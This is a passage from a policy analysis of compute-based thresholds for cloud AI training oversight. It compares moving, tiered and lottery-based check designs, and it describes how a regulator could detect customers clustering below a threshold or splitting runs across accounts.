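This improvement reduces coverage. After two years the moving threshold is 16 times as high, and runs between the old and new thresholds are no longer covered. Algorithms will also have improved. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a run at the old threshold will produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute two years earlier. A threshold that follows the largest runs suits a regulator concerned with the newest capabilities, but not one concerned with a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon.

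Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review their threshold regularly with industry rather than tie it to a formula. The government would lower the threshold if more efficient training makes smaller runs dangerous, and raise it if society becomes better at managing the risks. This lets the government respond to evidence, but customers can't predict how the threshold will change.

Raising the threshold on a timetable creates a different problem, because developers may wait for the next increase. If the threshold quadruples every January, a developer planning a November training run of 3*T* can avoid the check by waiting two months. On the capability scale used earlier, releasing a model two months late leaves a developer as far behind as training it with 42 per cent less compute. A leading developer would therefore rarely wait, but a company training a model to handle its own insurance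 claims might.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a cost test that would have adjusted its threshold automatically. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so developers can use more compute before the bill applies, and the cost of the duties stays the same share of the cost of a training run at the threshold. If a cloud tier used a cost test, the figure could come from the provider's invoice, but a discount or bundled contract could then change a customer's tier.

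### Checks below the threshold

A customer has less reason to shrink its run if staying below *T* doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the check. But the chance of a check has to be high to make much difference. If one in ten customers below *T* had to undergo the full check, the largest cut would fall only from 27 to 26 per cent. If one in three had to, it would fall to 23 per cent.

These figures assume that the chance of a check is the same at every size below *T*, which would burden small customers heavily. If the regulator checked one in three customers between *T*/2 and *T* and none below, it would create another jump at *T*/2. The two jumps would cause nearly seven runs to be scaled down instead of four. Checking everyone above 0.9*T* would move the threshold to 0.9*T*. A power to check customers below *T* therefore needs either a chance that rises gradually with size or grounds unrelated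 to size.

Grounds such as linked owners or a false address make more sense, because they target customers who split or hide their runs. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could make its own spot checks, since so few companies rent computing on this scale. Providers could also report suspicious customers, as American banks do when customers split cash deposits. The EU's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP depends instead on what the model can do.

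In the United States, the 2024 proposal would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security prohibit or set conditions on cloud services for foreign people and places of concern, regardless of the amount of compute, according to Simpson Thacher (2024). Under the November rule, the Bureau can also impose a licence requirement by telling a supplier that its chips are at risk of reaching a restricted data centre, as National Law Review reports. The Bureau then doesn't have to prove what the supplier knew, but this power concerns the same use above 12,000,000 units and doesn't reach small customers.

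These powers create uncertainty for customers. A developer at 0.7*T* can't know whether it will have to stop for a review, and may reserve extra time in case it does. Banks' experience with cash also suggests that providers who fear a penalty would report many innocent customers.

### Published proposals for cloud checks

Egan and Heim come closest to a graduated system. In 2023 they proposed light identity checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence above a threshold, then set at about the compute used to train GPT-4. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the required checks would lose access.

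This separates the identity check from the expensive tier, but leaves a single jump in obligations at the top. The warnings add no duties, but give the provider time to finish its checks before the customer reaches the threshold. However, the customer also learns from them exactly how much more compute it can use.

Egan and Heim's threshold counts all the computing a customer rents for a project, not just the final training run. They estimate that experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times the compute of the final run. A tier at 10²⁵ FLOP of metered use could therefore apply to a developer whose finished model took only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could drop below the tier by moving its experiments to another provider, without making its model less capable.

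The identity check in the 2024 Commerce proposal had no size threshold, so a foreign customer couldn't have avoided it by renting less. Even this flat duty would have required significant record-keeping, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Providers would also have had to certify their identity programmes to the Bureau every year and been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance, according to Baker Botts.

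*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the sharpest jump in obligations. Providers would have to refuse computing above set thresholds to anyone who had not passed the checks, and governments could use the same system to enforce a pause in AI development. Developers would treat approval as routine paperwork if it were quick and nearly certain, but if it became a licence that was slow or hard to get, their incentive to stay below the thresholds would be closer to the one Nvidia faced in China.

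The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up a worldwide licensing framework with tiers based on country rather than customers' volumes. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew most of it, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also removed a licence exception for low processing performance. The replacement has only one threshold for customers linked to the restricted countries, so it provides no evidence on how companies would respond to several.

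### The case for one sharp threshold

Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold partly because everyone can tell whether they are above or below it. A regulator has to prove only one number, and a customer can plan around it. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, told the US government that providers could monitor and limit each customer's compute through ordinary billing. With three tiers, however, each provider needs three procedures and has more boundaries to argue about, and a lottery also requires it to convince customers that the draw was fair.

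Heim and Koessler add that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Relative cost also supports this, because a given compliance cost is a smaller share of a larger run's budget.

Egan and Heim give another reason not to worry about the jump. They expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That is true of cloud customers as a whole, since hardly any train large models. It is less convincing for AI developers, since the public estimates, though rough, show no gap just above the EU threshold.

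A stronger argument is that making the check cheaper does more good than dividing it. The table below compares the designs for the 27 planned runs between *T* and 8*T*. It gives lost capability in days of progress by the best models, with halving a run equal to a loss of about 77 days.

| Design | Largest cut | Runs that shrink, out of 27 | Average loss per planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 600,000 dollars | 27% | 4.1 | 2.6 days |
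| Three steps of 200,000 dollars at *T*, 2*T* and 4*T* | 17% | 5.4 | 1.7 days |
| Charge of 10% on compute above *T* | 9% | 27 | 10.4 days |
| Lottery for a 600,000-dollar review, certain from 4*T* | 2% | 18 | 1.5 days |
| One jump of 100,000 dollars | 13% | 1.8 | 0.5 days |

Reducing the cost to 100,000 dollars cuts the average loss by about four-fifths, and every run above *T* still gets the full check. A cost this low may be realistic for many customers. Customers who buy computing on this scale usually negotiate with the provider's sales team, as Egan and Heim note, and providers may already investigate them to make sure they can pay. A regulator could require a decision before the reservation starts, let customers reuse one provider's identity check at another, and limit the questions to those it will act on.

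On this comparison, a sharp threshold is better only if the regulator can make the check cheap. If the duties include an outside audit that costs at least 600,000 dollars, it would be better to require the audit only from 4*T*, where it adds 1.5 per cent to the price of a run, and keep the basic checks at a lower threshold.

### Watching for clustering after launch

To find out whether customers are staying below the tier, a regulator needs figures from both above and below it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that could supply them. The provider would estimate the FLOP of each job from chip use, much as the EU's guidelines allow, then add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it had billed.

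The regulator should ask for these totals from about a quarter of *T* upward, without names at first. It also needs at least a year of records from before it announced the tier, because customers may react to the announcement. Chinese buyers might have done so if the chip controls had come with six months' notice.

Suppose the regulator compares the number of runs between 0.8*T* and *T* with the number between *T* and 1.25*T*. The two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so without a threshold each should contain about three of the runs in the example. If everyone responded to the 600,000-dollar jump, there would be seven runs below *T* and none above. All seven would fall below *T* by chance only once in 128 cases, so even this small sample would be fairly strong evidence of bunching.

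Real counts would probably be less clear. With six runs below and two above, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the regulator would need another year of data. A 100,000-dollar jump would leave about five runs below and one above, which would be even harder to detect, though a response that small would also do little harm.

The regulator should make the same comparison around other sizes, such as *T*/2, and in records from before the announcement. An equally large drop there would suggest that popular cluster sizes or standard contracts, rather than the rule, explain the drop at *T*.

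If there is a real cluster, the next step is to find out how customers got below the line. The regulator can count runs by account and again by ultimate owner. If several owners are above *T* while all their accounts are below it, they are splitting work across accounts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that finding customers who spread work over several providers would probably require the providers to share information, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Alternatively, each provider could send its totals to the regulator under the customer's tax number.

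Detecting other kinds of avoidance requires different records. Providers could record both the size of run a customer first asked about and the size it ordered. If many customers asked about 1.2*T* and then ordered 0.98*T*, that would indicate real cuts in run size. Customers that pass the 80 per cent warning, stop, and release models that seem too capable for the compute they used may have done the rest of the training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell large training runs from other work using data they already hold. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that nobody has systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their training as other work.

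The regulator should decide before launch what result would make it act, so that it can't explain away an unwelcome result. A reasonable trigger would be a drop at *T* that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, is absent from the earlier records, and remains after combining accounts with the same owner. If customers are cutting their runs, the regulator should first make the check cheaper or faster, and divide the duties into smaller steps only if that fails. If they are splitting runs, smaller steps would give them more thresholds to avoid, so the regulator should instead improve how it combines accounts. If the models just below *T* do as well as those above it on tests of dangerous capabilities, the regulator should lower the threshold or check more customers below it, even if there is no cluster.
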